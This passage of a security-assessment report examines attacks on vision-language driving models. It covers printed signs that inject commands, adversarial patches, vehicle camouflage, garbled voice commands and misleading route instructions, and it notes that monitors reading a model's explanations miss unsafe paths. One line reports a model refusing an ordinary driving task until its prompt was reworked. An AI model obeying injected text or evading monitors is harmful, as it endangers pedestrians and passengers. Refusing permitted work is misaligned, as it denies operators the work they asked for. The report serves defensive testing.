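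The team attacked two drone tasks and two driving tasks. The main driving task used DriveLM, a research system that prompts a language model with a chain of questions about six camera views and ends with a high-level action such as "brake". The team tested two general-purpose models, GPT-4o and InternVL2.5 8B, on these questions, using real street photographs with the sign edited in. For the other driving task, they mounted a camera on a small robotic vehicle in a university hallway, blocked its way with a second vehicle, and placed signs printed on paper in two positions. The table shows the share of outputs that matched the attacker's chosen action.

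| Test | Model | No sign | CHAI sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Street photos used in the search | GPT-4o | 6.2% | 81.8% |
| | InternVL2.5 8B | 29.4% | 54.7% |
| Street photos of new scenes | GPT-4o | 2.1% | 81.9% |
| | InternVL2.5 8B | 33.1% | 51.3% |
| Small vehicle, first position | GPT-4o | 4.3% | 87.8% |
| | InternVL2.5 8B | 17.4% | 54.3% |
| Small vehicle, second position | GPT-4o | 4.3% | 92.5% |
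| | InternVL2.5 8B | 17.4% | 42.1% |

The result for GPT-4o is strong, and it holds on scenes not used in the search. The result for InternVL is much weaker. On new street scenes, its results with and without the sign have overlapping margins of error of about 15 points either way. Burbano and colleagues attribute the difference between the models to GPT-4o's better reading ability.

CHAI also beat SceneTAP on every task, but the margin varied widely. The claim that it is up to ten times as effective comes from a drone-landing task, where GPT-4o followed CHAI's sign 73% of the time and SceneTAP's 6%. On the driving photographs, the figures were 82% and about 56%. CHAI had an advantage because it refined its signs using the target model's answers, while SceneTAP got one attempt per image.

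Failed attacks matter as much to a tester as successful ones. Two plain signs telling the car to drive on had no effect on GPT-4o, which kept stopping for the pedestrians ahead. When the team changed only the appearance of one sign, GPT-4o drove on. Nobody knows why. In UC Santa Cruz's *Misleading text in the physical world can hijack AI-enabled robots*, Alvaro Cardenas, one of the project's leaders, calls the model a black box that gives different answers at different times. Overall, a sign's wording matters more than its appearance. When the goal was to make the car proceed, phrases from the search succeeded 66% of the time in a plain design and 84% in an optimised one. A poorly chosen phrase succeeded only 58% of the time, even in an optimised design.

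GPT-4o's explanations show that it followed the signs partly because it misjudged their authority. On the small vehicle, the model noted the robot ahead and the risk of hitting it, but took the sign as a hint that moving forward was safe. In a street scene with pedestrians crossing, it described the hostile sign as a traffic signal. The distinction between false evidence and a command is therefore less clear in practice than in theory. Signs in Chinese, Spanish, and a mix of Spanish and English also worked in individual examples, so people nearby may not be able to read the text that makes the car move.

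The rates measure the model's outputs. For the small vehicle, the team photographed the scene from different positions and in different light, and scored the command the model gave for each photograph. The only closed-loop test used a drone in a simulator. The drone landed on the safe roof in every run without the sign, and on the hazardous roof in 92% of runs with the sign. CHAI has no equivalent closed-loop figure for a car.

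### Tests on newer models

GPT-4o and InternVL2.5 have both been succeeded by newer models, and tests published in 2026 had mixed results. In *Physical Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models*, Ling, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested ten models with a weaker attacker, who can't query the target system and doesn't know what its user will ask. With a camera on a small ground vehicle, the attack succeeded more than 80% of the time across changes in distance, text angle, lighting and motion blur. However, success only meant that a target word appeared in the output, not that the vehicle made a wrong turn.

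Chang and colleagues found nearly the opposite when they tested plain text on GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and four other models, mostly in image editing and household-robot tasks. Most of the models could read the text but seldom acted on it. In one comparison, GPT-5 followed none of the misleading texts, while GPT-4o followed 8%. Phrasing borrowed from attacks on chatbots raised the average rate at which GPT-4o followed the text in image editing from 8% to 29%, but adding more of that phrasing lowered the rate to 5%.

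GPT-5's result is less reassuring because it also followed only 3.7% of the helpful texts, such as warnings, while GPT-4o followed 65%. A model that ignores every sign would get a perfect score on a test that uses only hostile signs. In one edited street scene from Chang and colleagues, an unprotected model turned because of an advertisement. In another, it drove past a road-closed sign.

No study here reports how a hostile sign affects a moving, full-size car driven by a current model, and *Devil in the Lens* (2026) still describes research on physical prompt injection as limited. Such a trial is now possible, since *DrivingBench* (2026) had general-purpose models drive a real Toyota Corolla. In that study, GPT-6 Astra refused to drive in an empty parking lot until the team reframed the task and heavily reworked the prompt. Results from one prompt may therefore not hold for another, so testers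 should use the exact prompt that the car uses.

### Designing a trial

The example car is waiting at a crossing while a pedestrian crosses the road. The tester wants to know whether text on a sign can make the car start moving.

A test needs at least four versions of the scene: one with no sign, one with harmless text of the same length and appearance as the hostile text, one with the hostile text, and one with a real instruction that the car should follow. CHAI lacks the harmless version. For the no-attack runs in its small-vehicle test, the team removed the objects that carried the signs, so the rise from 4% to 88% includes the effect of an extra object in view as well as the effect of the words. *Typographic Attack Against VLM-based AI-generated Image Detection* (2026) shows how large that first effect can be. In a task unrelated to driving, random text fooled some models in up to a quarter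 of cases, though instructions of the same length fooled them more often.

Suppose the taxi sets off in 5% of runs with no sign, 30% with a harmless sign and 85% with the hostile one. The hostile wording then accounts for 55 points of the 80-point rise. The other 25 points also reflect a fault, but one that any shop sign could trigger. The no-sign runs matter because models make mistakes without an attacker. In *SignReasoner* (2026), the best general-purpose model described only 68% of genuine traffic signs correctly.

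A tester who tries one plain sign and sees the car stay put has learned very little and may have missed a risk, as the failed signs in CHAI show. The tester should use a test bench to search for hostile text against the car's own model, and choose the text before the final runs.

The final runs need to use places and views that the search for effective signs did not. In the drone-landing task, GPT-4o followed signs that Burbano and colleagues had tailored to individual scenes 84% of the time in those scenes, but only 48% of the time in new ones. It followed signs made to work across many scenes 73% of the time in familiar scenes and 71% of the time in new ones. Testing only in familiar scenes would therefore have made the tailored signs look more dangerous, although they are less dangerous when the attacker can't predict the camera's exact view.

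**Distance and viewing time.** Text pasted into an image file is always sharp. *Extended to Reality* (2026) separates tests that use such text from tests with text on real objects filmed by a camera. *When Prompts Control Robots* (2026) fed text straight to household robots' models, so it calls its success rates an upper bound. A passing car also has little time to read a sign. If the taxi can read one from 25 metres away until it drops out of view at 5, then at 50 km/h it has 1.4 seconds, or 14 planning cycles. If it waits at a crossing for 20 seconds with the sign in view, it goes through 200 cycles. Close-up photographs therefore exaggerate the danger to a passing car. A trial also has to include stops, because drive-bys alone would miss the danger to a waiting car.

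A model can give different answers to the same question, so Burbano and colleagues ran each street photograph eleven times to establish the normal action. With only a few runs, testers can wrongly conclude that a sign is harmless. If a sign fails to mislead the model in all 20 runs, its true success rate could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence. Ruling out a rate above 1% takes about 300 failures in a row.

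The tester should also report results for each scene. An overall failure rate of 80% could mean that the model fails in 80% of trials at every crossing, or that it fails every time at 80% of the crossings. In the second case, an attacker could choose a crossing where the model always fails. The number of attempts matters too. The Decoder reports that prompt injection succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 at least once in more than 30% of test cases when the attacker had ten attempts. If the attempts were independent and equally likely to succeed, the success rate would be only about 3.5% per attempt, but a fleet of taxis may pass the same sign hundreds of times a day.

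*ICR-Drive* (2026) argues for judging language-driven cars in closed-loop simulation rather than by their answers to questions. In the example, the attack should count as successful if the taxi enters the crossing while the pedestrian is on it. If the taxi stands 3 metres back and pulls away at 2 metres per second squared, it needs 1.7 seconds to reach the crossing, so the sign has to mislead the model in about 17 planning cycles nearly in a row. A success rate on single photographs can't show whether that happens. Counting correct commands can also hide risk, for instance when the right command comes too late. The tester should therefore log the car's position, speed and braking along with the model's response time.

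### From a research system to a production car

In the CHAI driving tests, a general-purpose model chose one action from a short list, and nothing else influenced the decision. A production car has more sensors, a path planner trained on driving and usually some separate check on the path. The experiments don't show that signs can trick AI into pushing through redundant safety measures, as The Drive claimed in *Research shows how self driving AI can be hijacked*, because DriveLM had no independent safety layer. They also don't show that production cars are safe. Burbano and colleagues note that training a model for a specific task doesn't by itself remove such weaknesses, and they left models tuned for driving to future work.

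The harm the sign can cause depends on the situation. The example taxi reaches the crossing at about 3.5 metres per second, and its emergency brake can stop it from that speed in less than a metre. If the radar detects the pedestrian in the taxi's path in time, the sign causes a jolt but no injury. The brake does not offer this protection in the red-light case, which is the basis for the sign's severe impact rating.

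## Testing with altered images, patches and camouflage

A hostile sign works because the model reads its words. An attacker can also alter what the camera sees without using a readable message, by faintly changing every pixel, displaying a printed pattern (an adversarial patch) or painting a whole vehicle (camouflage). A passer-by may notice nothing, or may see only what looks like a poster. Reported success rates for these attacks range from 11% to 97%, and much of the difference comes from how each research team defined success.

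### How a small change can move the answer

A vision-language model's image encoder, the network that turns an image into visual tokens, combines small contributions from a huge number of pixels. An attacker who knows how each pixel affects the result can change all of them slightly so that their effects add up.

Suppose a simple detector multiplies each of a million pixel values, all between 0 and 1, by a weight of either +0.001 or −0.001, and reports a red light if the sum is above 0. A photograph of a red light scores +8. Random changes of 0.01 per pixel mostly cancel out, moving the score by about 0.01. But if an attacker lowers every pixel with a positive weight by 0.01 and raises every pixel with a negative weight by the same amount, the score falls by 1,000,000 × 0.001 × 0.01 = 10, to −2. The detector then misses the red light, although no pixel has changed by more than 1% of its range.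 Real encoders are more complicated than a weighted sum, but for small changes they often behave much like one.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Black-Box Adversarial Attack on Vision Language Models for Autonomous Driving*, state the attacker's problem for a driving model. In simplified notation, it is:

find δ such that f(x + δ, t) ∈ R⁻, subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

Here x is the camera input, t is the fixed text prompt, and f is the driving model. R⁻ is the set of responses that contradict the scene or break traffic rules. The attacker looks for a change δ, with size ‖δ‖ no greater than ε, that puts the response in R⁻. In whole-image attacks, ‖δ‖ is usually the largest change to any single pixel value.

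A patch attack limits the area instead. The altered image is

x′ = (1 − M) × x + M × δ

where M is 1 inside the patch and 0 everywhere else. A moving car sees a patch from changing distances and angles, so a pattern tuned to one view may fail in the next. Designers therefore simulate many views and lighting conditions and choose the pattern that works best on average across them.

### Attacking a model without access to it

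Early work on language-model drivers bypassed the camera. In 2024, Song and colleagues passed false object detections to four driving agents built on language models, and 63.26% of cases ended in a crash or a traffic violation. The results showed how much harm false detections could do, but not whether an attacker outside the car could cause them.

An attacker needs the model's internals to solve the formula directly. Without them, an attacker can query the model repeatedly and keep the changes that help, or build the attack on a substitute model and hope it transfers to the target. Transfer is plausible because many vision-language models use encoders related to CLIP, a model that matches images with captions. A change that moves a picture of a red light towards "green light" in one encoder may have a similar effect in a related one.

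Wang and colleagues relied on their attack transferring to the target models, which they never queried. An auxiliary language model worked backwards from a bad driving decision to false observations that would justify it. The team then altered the image until its CLIP representation was close to that of the false observations.

The attack lowered the benchmark score of Dolphins, a research model tuned for driving questions, from 44.88 to 34.67. GPT-4o's score fell from 47.61 to 33.90. The score of DriveLM, the system also used in the CHAI sign tests, fell from 53.55 to 46.32, but its accuracy component stayed at 70.00. Most of DriveLM's drop came from measures of matching and wording, so its lower score doesn't necessarily mean it made worse driving decisions.

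In a closed-loop test in the CARLA simulator, the attack cut the driving score of LMDrive, a language-model driving agent, from 49.29 to 39.99. The share of the route completed fell from 59% to 55%. The penalty factor, which drops when the car commits more or worse violations, fell from 0.86 to 0.77, though Wang and colleagues don't give a collision count. The attack changed the camera data directly, which a real attacker could do only by tampering with the camera or the software behind it.

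For the physical test, the team drove two small robot vehicles around a home-made track. Dolphins output a command, such as going straight, and a second language model converted it into wheel speeds and steering. Each vehicle drove each of three routes three times without printed patches and three times with them. The vehicles completed 13 of 18 runs without a collision when there were no patches, but only 2 of 18 with patches.

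The drop is too large to be chance, but its cause is less certain because the team did not test a harmless pattern of the same size, which might also have hidden part of a sign or confused the model. The team also removed the limit ε for the printed patches, so this result doesn't show whether changes too faint to notice would have the same effect. The paper calls the robots "real AD vehicles", but the test did not use a full-size car or a public road.

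### Printed patches and painted vehicles

*PhysPatch* (Guo, Jia and colleagues, 2026) used much smaller patches, covering about 1% of the image, to make a model report a stop sign that wasn't there. The team built the patches on three CLIP encoders and tested them on 992 street photographs and 12 general-purpose models. When asked for the object most likely to influence the car's next decision, GPT-4o reported the false stop sign in 40.3% of cases, Claude Sonnet 4 in 14.5% and Qwen2.5-VL-max in 10.9%. None of the models reported one without the patch. Two earlier patch methods, designed for simpler vision systems, never exceeded 8.8%.

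A phantom stop sign could make the example car brake for no reason, causing the same harm as the false hazard message. But Guo and colleagues tested how models described scenes rather than how they drove, and fitted each patch to a single photograph. They demonstrated the attack in ten real-world scenes but gave no success rate. They also left out models tuned for driving, arguing that these are overfitted to narrow situations. That is reasonable for a study of general-purpose models, but it leaves open how a car's own model would respond.

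In *Universal Camouflage Attack on Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving*, Kong, Yu and colleagues (2025) covered an entire vehicle with a hostile texture in images rendered in CARLA. The texture pushes the encoder's representation of the vehicle as far as possible from the normal one, so the attack doesn't depend on the question the model gets. Against Dolphins, the attack succeeded in 78% of planning tests, 56% of prediction tests and 28% of perception tests, while a random texture never succeeded.

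An assessor who only asked the model what it saw would have missed most of the failures in its plans, so tests need to cover planning as well as perception.

The attack also weakened with distance, from 78% at 5 metres to 56% at 10. The example car needs about 12 metres for an emergency stop from 50 km/h, so these distances are most relevant to slow traffic and queues. The attack also got weaker as the camera angle became shallower. The tests used steep angles, between 22.5 and 67.5 degrees, but a car's own camera looks at the vehicle ahead almost horizontally. Kong and colleagues acknowledge that the attack works mainly when the attacker has access to the model's internals.

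### One patch, three driving systems

*Comparative Analysis of Patch Attack on VLM-Based Autonomous Driving Architectures* (Fernandez, MohajerAnsari and colleagues, March 2026) compared the research systems Dolphins, OmniDrive and LeapVAD in the CARLA driving simulator. In one scenario, the car approaches a pedestrian crossing at 30 km/h. In the other, it drives at 85 km/h beside a concrete barrier. The attacker can place a patch at the roadside and query the models, but can't inspect their internals. The table shows the share of frames in which each system gave the unsafe advice the attacker wanted, and the share of frames at the crossing in which it mentioned the pedestrian.

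| System | Unsafe advice, no patch | Unsafe advice, patch | Pedestrian mentioned, no patch | Pedestrian mentioned, patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolphins | 3.8% | 76.0% | 92.3% | 21.2% |
| OmniDrive | 5.1% | 73.5% | 89.7% | 34.8% |
| LeapVAD | 6.3% | 75.0% | 94.6% | 48.2% |

LeapVAD's output mentioned the pedestrian in 48.2% of the attacked frames at the crossing, but its advice was unsafe in 68.4% of them. These shares add up to 116.6%, so at least 16.6% of the frames had both a mention and unsafe advice. The team counted keywords, so some of the mentions may have been statements that no pedestrian was there. Even so, the result fits Kong and colleagues' finding that an attack can change a model's driving plan more often than its description of the scene.

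The bad advice also persisted, with the longest unbroken run averaging 6.2 to 7.8 sampled frames. The frames were half a second apart, so that is more than three seconds. The example car would make about thirty plans in that time.

Fernandez and colleagues call these experiments closed-loop, but they describe capturing video of the approach and scoring the models' advice frame by frame, and they report no collisions. Whether wrong advice leads to a crash depends partly on how close the car is when the error ends. The patches worked best from 25 to 10 metres away. If the example car approaches the crossing at 30 km/h and a patch makes it hold its speed over that stretch, it outputs 18 wrong plans in 1.8 seconds but can still stop before the crossing by braking at 3.5 m/s². If the error lasts until 5 metres from the crossing, the car has to brake at 6.9 m/s².

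If the patch makes the car accelerate at 1.5 metres per second squared from 25 metres to 5 metres before the crossing, full emergency braking at 5 metres still leaves it entering the crossing at about 25 km/h. To prevent this, the radar-based brake, which a printed pattern can't mislead, would have to act about 8 metres before the crossing. All these cases could produce a similar share of bad frames.

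The same group measured transfer between the three systems in a paper presented in April 2026, Fernandez, MohajerAnsari and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transferability in Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving*. They built one patch on each system and tried it on the other two. These are the success rates at the crossing, with five trials per pairing:

| Patch built on | Tested on Dolphins | Tested on OmniDrive | Tested on LeapVAD |
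|---|---|---|---|
| Dolphins | 76.0% | 58.3% | 62.1% |
| OmniDrive | 61.7% | 84.4% | 68.5% |
| LeapVAD | 65.2% | 72.1% | 71.7% |

Patches developed on one system still succeeded against another 58 to 72% of the time, and 62 to 74% in the motorway scenario. The LeapVAD patch worked as well on OmniDrive as on LeapVAD. The paper gives a "transfer rate" of 0.85 for that pairing, but its formula, success on the target divided by success on the source, gives 1.01, so the raw success rates are safer to use.

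Fernandez and colleagues attribute 77 to 82% of the systems' vulnerability to the vision encoder. They think OmniDrive is slightly protected because its encoder comes from a different branch of the CLIP family than the other two systems' encoders. Combining the predictions of several models helped only modestly, and 58 to 64% of attacks still succeeded. A carmaker therefore can't assume that a second language model will catch the first one's mistakes, especially if their encoders are related.

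The two papers don't support a ranking of the systems. In the motorway scenario, LeapVAD was the most vulnerable system in the comparison, at 81.7%, but the least vulnerable to its own patch in the transfer study, at 73.9%.

Transfer can raise an attack's feasibility rating. The first attacker's total for the printed sign was 14 points, or medium feasibility, and 3 of those points were for inside knowledge of the taxi's model. An attacker whose patch works across models doesn't need that knowledge. With the other factors unchanged, the total falls to 11, which means high feasibility.

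### Attacks on image sequences

Driving models often take in video, so an attacker can also target the relationship between frames. *Transferable Spatial Temporal Coherence Adversarial Attack on Black-Box Vision Language Models* (Bin Jahlan, Alhothali and Alhothali, October 2026) describes a two-stage attack. The first stage alters important objects in selected frames. The second alters the moving regions so that successive frames no longer fit together well, and the model may lose track of the order of events.

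On 800 videos from the BDD100K driving dataset, the full attack succeeded against Qwen2.5-VL in 84.2% of cases, Video-LLaVA in 71% and Dolphins in 46.2%. On 85 scenes from the nuScenes dataset, the rates were 96.5%, 83% and 47.1%. These are the highest rates of any study here, but they are the weakest evidence of danger because the team counted a success whenever the model's descriptions before and after the attack shared less than half their words. A harmless rewording would count as a successful attack. For example, "The car waits at a red light" and "The vehicle has stopped for a traffic signal" share only two of 13 distinct words.

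A model can also describe the same video differently if asked twice. Bin Jahlan and colleagues asked about each original and altered video only once, so they couldn't measure this variation. It is also unclear whether disrupting the order of events caused the improvement from the first stage to the second. For Video-LLaVA, success rose from 32.6% to 71%, but the images also became more distorted, with their similarity to the originals falling from 0.93 to 0.82 (1 means identical).

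They suggest that training on driving scenes made Dolphins more resistant. But Wang and colleagues found Dolphins to be one of the two weakest models in their question-answering tests, so readers can conclude little from a single robustness figure.

| Test of Dolphins | Attacker's access to Dolphins | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, altered image files | None | Benchmark score | Fell from 44.88 to 34.67 |
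| Wang and colleagues, small vehicles | None | Runs completed without a collision | Fell from 13 to 2 of 18 |
| Kong and colleagues, rendered camouflage | Full | Successful attacks on planning | 78% |
| Fernandez and colleagues, simulated patch | Queries | Frames with unsafe advice | 76.0%, against 3.8% without a patch |
| Fernandez and colleagues, patch built on another system | None | Success rate at the crossing | 61.7% and 65.2% |
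| Bin Jahlan and colleagues, altered videos | None | Descriptions with mostly different words | 46.2% and 47.1% |

### Why some tests find language models robust

MohajerAnsari, Salarpour and colleagues (2025), in *On the Natural Robustness of Vision-Language Models Against Visual Perception Attacks*, reached a much more favourable conclusion. They trained six vision-language models to recognise traffic signs, choose a steering direction and detect vehicles. They then tested the models against three published attacks, which used shadows on signs, patches on the road and camouflage on vehicles. None of the models had seen attacked images in training.

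Conventional networks trained on the same data lost 35 to 40 percentage points of accuracy. The vision-language models lost 8.7 points on average when each was trained for a single task, slightly more than the "less than 8%" reported in the paper's abstract. The worst loss was 15.8 points, on traffic signs. The best model, NVILA-8B, lost 13 points on signs but almost nothing on the other two tasks.

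This can be consistent with the attacks described above because the three attacks were designed for other networks. The table compares accuracy under attack for the attacks' original target networks, the conventional networks in this study, and the vision-language models.

| Task | Original target | Other conventional network | Vision-language models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic signs | 1.8% | 55.8% | 79.6–86.5% |
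| Steering direction | 2.5% | 50.5% | 78.2–99.3% |
| Vehicle detection | 2.5% | 62.3% | 80.1–99.8% |

Models are more accurate under attack the more they differ from the network the attack was designed to fool. Poor transfer to very different networks would explain this, but the vision-language models could also be more robust. To distinguish these explanations, a tester has to design an attack against the vision-language model itself.

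Kong and colleagues come close to doing this. One of the textures they tried on Dolphins was RAUCA, the camouflage method that MohajerAnsari and colleagues used for vehicle detection. RAUCA, which was designed to fool conventional detectors, succeeded in 24% of tests on average. Kong and colleagues' own texture, designed for Dolphins, succeeded in 54%, so the model appeared less resistant when the attack was built for it.

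The tasks also differ in how many answers they allow. A model that names one of 42 signs or chooses between left, right and straight on picks from a short list, and a shift in its representation may be too small to change its choice. A model that writes driving advice or plans a path can go wrong in many more ways. Fine-tuned models may therefore be useful as a second check on sign recognition, but this doesn't mean they can safely plan a path when someone attacks them directly.

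A model can also seem robust because its output depends little on the camera image. He, Lu and colleagues tested this in May 2026 in *Does Visual Information Play a Decisive Role in Vision-Language-Action Model Driving Behavior?*, using Impromptu-VLA, a driving model with 3 billion parameters. Its inputs are a front-camera image and a text prompt containing the car's recent motion. When they removed the image, the model's average open-loop error rose only from 0.311 to 0.333 metres, or 7.1%. Recent motion was enough to predict most of the next three seconds, since cars usually continue much as before.

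The closed-loop simulator included hazards that couldn't be inferred from the car's past motion, such as a vehicle standing in its path. Removing the image in this simulator lowered the safety score by 14.6%. Reducing the image's resolution by 90% lowered the score by 31.5%, even though it raised the open-loop error by only 2.6%. A test that only removes the image therefore doesn't show the most harm an attack could do.

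The model already collided in 76.6% of the closed-loop scenarios without any attack, which limits how many collisions an attack could add. He and colleagues also tested only one model. Still, if removing the image barely changes the open-loop path, an attack that barely changes it is little evidence of robustness.

### Choosing the tests

None of the published studies tested a printed pattern on a full-size car driven by a current model, which leaves a large gap in the evidence for the example car. An assessor can work towards such a test in stages, using cheap tests to decide which expensive ones are worth running.

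1. **Measure dependence on the camera.** Run the planner with normal images, blank images and low-resolution images, in recorded scenes and in a closed-loop simulator. If its path hardly changes in the recorded scenes, they are unsuitable for judging image attacks.
2. **Attack the car's own model digitally.** The manufacturer has the model's internals and should use them, because attackers may find a close substitute. Digital runs are cheap enough to cover thousands of scenes and reveal the weak ones.
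3. **Build attacks on other models and try them on the car.** If the car's model is a distilled student of a downloadable teacher, as with Alpamayo, the teacher is an obvious substitute for an attacker to use. None of the transfer results above covers that pairing.
4. **Close the loop.** Repeat the attacks in a closed-loop simulator, and record collisions, speed and the distance at which the wrong output ends.
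5. **Print the strongest patterns.** Test them on a closed track with a harmless pattern of the same size as a control. Printing and glare can destroy fine detail, so a pattern that works in an image file may fail on paper.

The test stages represent attackers with different kinds of access. An attacker needs access to the camera data to make a faint change to every pixel, so the success rate of this attack should be reported under tampered sensors or software. An attacker using a patch only needs access to a place the car passes. An average of the two success rates would not accurately describe either threat.

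Frames from the same run aren't independent trials, because a pattern that misleads the model in one frame will often mislead it in the next. Five runs of ten frames each are therefore closer to five observations than to fifty. If an attack causes no collision in five independent runs, its true collision rate could still be as high as 45%, at 95% confidence.

If the car filters its images before the model sees them, the assessor has to attack the filter and the model together. With the filter written as D, the attacker's problem becomes

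find δ such that f(D(x + δ), t) ∈ R⁻, subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

Testing old attack images against a new filter only shows whether the filter stops attacks that weren't designed to get past it. In Guo and colleagues' study, the best defence cut the patch's success rate on GPT-4o from 40.3% to 16.8%, but the team does not describe redesigning the patches to get past it. Wang and colleagues also kept their attack settings unchanged. One noise-removing filter raised LMDrive's driving score under attack from 39.99 to 47.47, close to the normal 49.29, while another filter lowered Dolphins' benchmark score from 34.67 to 26.05. The assessor should report the attack's success rate without the filter, with the filter, and with the filter after the attack has been redesigned to defeat it. The risk rating should use the last figure, because an attacker who can buy or query the car can also learn how its filter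 behaves.

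## Testing commands, memory and training data

Signs and patches reach the example car's model through its cameras. An attacker can also write to the text sources that feed the model's prompt, or tamper with its training data. Such attacks often have success rates above 70% in published tests, but only one of the tests covered here measured how many collisions the attack added.

### Garbled commands

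Speech recognition transcribes a spoken command before it reaches the model, and noise or an unfamiliar accent can garble the text. *ReasonBreak* (Teymoorianfard, Petit and colleagues, 2026) tested how garbled text affects NVIDIA's Alpamayo 1 and 1.5, since succeeded by the Alpamayo 2 models. The attacker can misspell or scramble words but must preserve the meaning, and sees only the models' outputs. The team edited the text directly, so the results don't show how easily someone in the cabin could cause the same errors by speaking.

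In the open-loop part, the team tried up to 100 garbled versions of the prompt on each of 195 recorded samples and counted the attack as a success if any version worked. In the closed-loop part, they ran 50 clips in NVIDIA's AlpaSim simulator and garbled the text once, at random, each time the model ran. An attack on the path succeeded if, for at least four steps in a row, the car was more than half a metre further from the recorded driver's position than in a clean run.

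| Test | Measure of success | Alpamayo 1 | Alpamayo 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded samples | Path error grew by more than 1 m | 33.6% | 11.5% |
| | Explanation changed in meaning overall | 83.6% | 42.2% |
| | Explanation at least twice as long | 24.8% | 10.2% |
| | No explanation at all | 4.7% | 8.8% |
| Simulation | Extra deviation over 0.5 m | 72% | 48% |
| | Extra deviation over 1 m | 58% | 34% |
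| | Extra deviation over 3 m | 32% | 20% |

The 72% corresponds to 36 of the 50 clips. In the same simulations, successful attacks on Alpamayo 1 added only about three or four collisions. Half a metre is a low threshold because the measure compares the car's position with a reference at the same moment, so it counts differences in speed as well as swerves. At 50 km/h, a car that matches the reference in the clean run but drives 1% slower under attack falls half a metre behind after 3.6 seconds. The rates at 3 metres, 32% and 20%, better indicate how often deviations are large enough that they could put a car in another lane.

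Simulated runs also vary by chance. Teymoorianfard and colleagues subtract the deviation of a clean run, but they don't report how often a second clean run would count as a successful attack, which anyone repeating the test needs to know. They report too few collisions for Alpamayo 1 to estimate a precise rate, and they give no equivalent count for Alpamayo 1.5, which often left the road even with clean text. In both models, wrong-lane and off-road incidents began about 0.4 to 1.3 seconds earlier on average under attack.

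Well-formed malicious instructions had almost no effect. The average path error was 0.84 to 0.88 metres with them in the prompt, slightly lower than the 0.93 metres with neutral text. Garbling a hostile prompt also disrupted the model about as often as garbling a neutral one. A tester who sees the model ignore dangerous commands could therefore pass a model that spelling mistakes can disturb.

As the prompt grew from 12 to 51 tokens, the success rate of attacks on Alpamayo 1's path rose from 15.4% to 53.0% on the recorded samples. This is a concern for the example car, whose prompt combines text from several sources. The model's output delay also grew in proportion to the length of the explanation, and a car at 50 km/h travels 1.4 metres in each extra tenth of a second.

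Teymoorianfard and colleagues also tested a simple defence, a text normaliser that puts everything in lower case, strips out symbols and matches misspelt words to a small fixed vocabulary. This cut the attack success rate for changing the overall explanation from 83.6% to 42.8%, with almost no added delay. The normaliser can't detect false statements that are spelt correctly, and the team didn't test it against an attacker who knows its rules. A small vocabulary could also turn an unusual street name into the wrong word, so the example car's operator would have to test it on real destinations.

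### Instructions that contradict the route

Alpamayo's indifference to hostile text doesn't extend to models that take their route from it. *ICR-Drive* tested LMDrive and BEVDriver, research systems that follow written navigation instructions, in the CARLA simulator. The team replayed each route with the same weather, traffic and random seed, and changed only the instructions. These are the results on short routes:

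| Instruction | LMDrive: driving score | LMDrive: route completed | BEVDriver: driving score | BEVDriver: route completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 70.4 | 74.9% | 70.2 | 81.3% |
| Reworded, same meaning | 55.5 | 59.6% | 61.2 | 69.4% |
| Vague | 55.2 | 57.7% | 60.4 | 62.0% |
| With typing errors | 56.0 | 62.7% | 69.7 | 76.2% |
| Contradicting the route | 36.8 | 45.5% | 37.7 | 43.3% |

Contradictory instructions nearly halved both scores, mainly because the cars didn't finish their routes. The penalty factor for collisions and violations fell much less, from 0.94 to 0.86 for LMDrive and from 0.87 to 0.86 for BEVDriver. The contradictory instruction replaced the genuine one, so a system that turned the wrong way was following the only instruction it had. The test doesn't show which instruction a system would follow if the prompt contained both.

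These systems are unstable on the longer routes. Typing errors raised LMDrive's score from 35.6 to 45.1, so a drop of similar size in another test may not mean much either. With vague instructions, the share of the route BEVDriver completed fell from 60% to 32%, while its penalty factor improved from 0.82 to 0.95, possibly because driving less of the route gave it fewer opportunities to break rules.

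Wording also affected the results. When GPT-4o wrote the contradictory instructions for the short routes, BEVDriver's score fell only to 57.4. LMDrive scored lower with GPT-4o's vague instructions (36.6) than with its contradictory ones (43.0), so an unclear request from an honest passenger can evidently do as much harm as a hostile one.

For the example car, the tester should keep the genuine route in the prompt and add a passenger's request that contradicts it. The tester should also run the original prompt, a reworded version and a garbled version, repeating the original at least once to measure chance variation. The tester should record wrong turns, stops and collisions separately.

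### When the explanation and the path disagree

Operators may not be able to detect attacks reliably by reading the model's explanation of each manoeuvre. In the *ReasonBreak* tests, the explanation often changed a lot while the path changed little, or the reverse. The parts of the explanation tended to change together, so an altered explanation could still be coherent.

*Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (October 2026) tested whether a model's planned path ends on the same side, left or right, as its stated move. For both Alpamayo models, the stated direction gave almost no information about where the path ended. The measure is crude, because a car can steer left round an obstacle on a right-hand bend and still end up to the right of where it was pointing. But road geometry alone is unlikely to explain the result, because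 another driving model, AutoVLA, gave a sharply different result on the same measure.

The design of the models helps explain why their text and planned path may not match. *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026) describes systems that produce both from the same visual features, without making the path depend on the text. Such a model can generate text saying the car is yielding to a pedestrian while planning a path that doesn't yield.

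Training can strengthen the connection between a model's explanations and its actions, but the 37% gain in consistency that NVIDIA reported for the first Alpamayo model evidently left a large gap between the two. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (2026) found that the models trained for the most accurate paths were among the most likely to give explanations that didn't fit their actions. The explanations of a version trained for consistency fit its actions best, but its path accuracy was about 5% lower.

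A monitor that reads the explanations will therefore approve dangerous paths that come with sensible text and raise alarms over strange text when the path is fine. On the recorded samples, attacks that changed the meaning of Alpamayo 1's explanation were followed by slightly fewer collisions than the clean text was. Teymoorianfard and colleagues examined four simulated Alpamayo 1 collisions, and in only two of them the explanation had changed enough shortly before the crash to count as a successful attack. They could see those changes by comparing against a clean run, which a monitor on the road doesn't have.

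Software could instead compare the text with the path while the car drives. *Drive the Thoughts* (2026) explains that this is difficult because the text refers to things in the scene, such as a cyclist, while the path is only a list of positions. The software must first locate the cyclist, and if it relies on the same cameras as the model, an attack on them may mislead it too. *Commit2Drive* (2026) notes that guaranteed limits, where systems offer them, come mainly from rule-based software outside the model.

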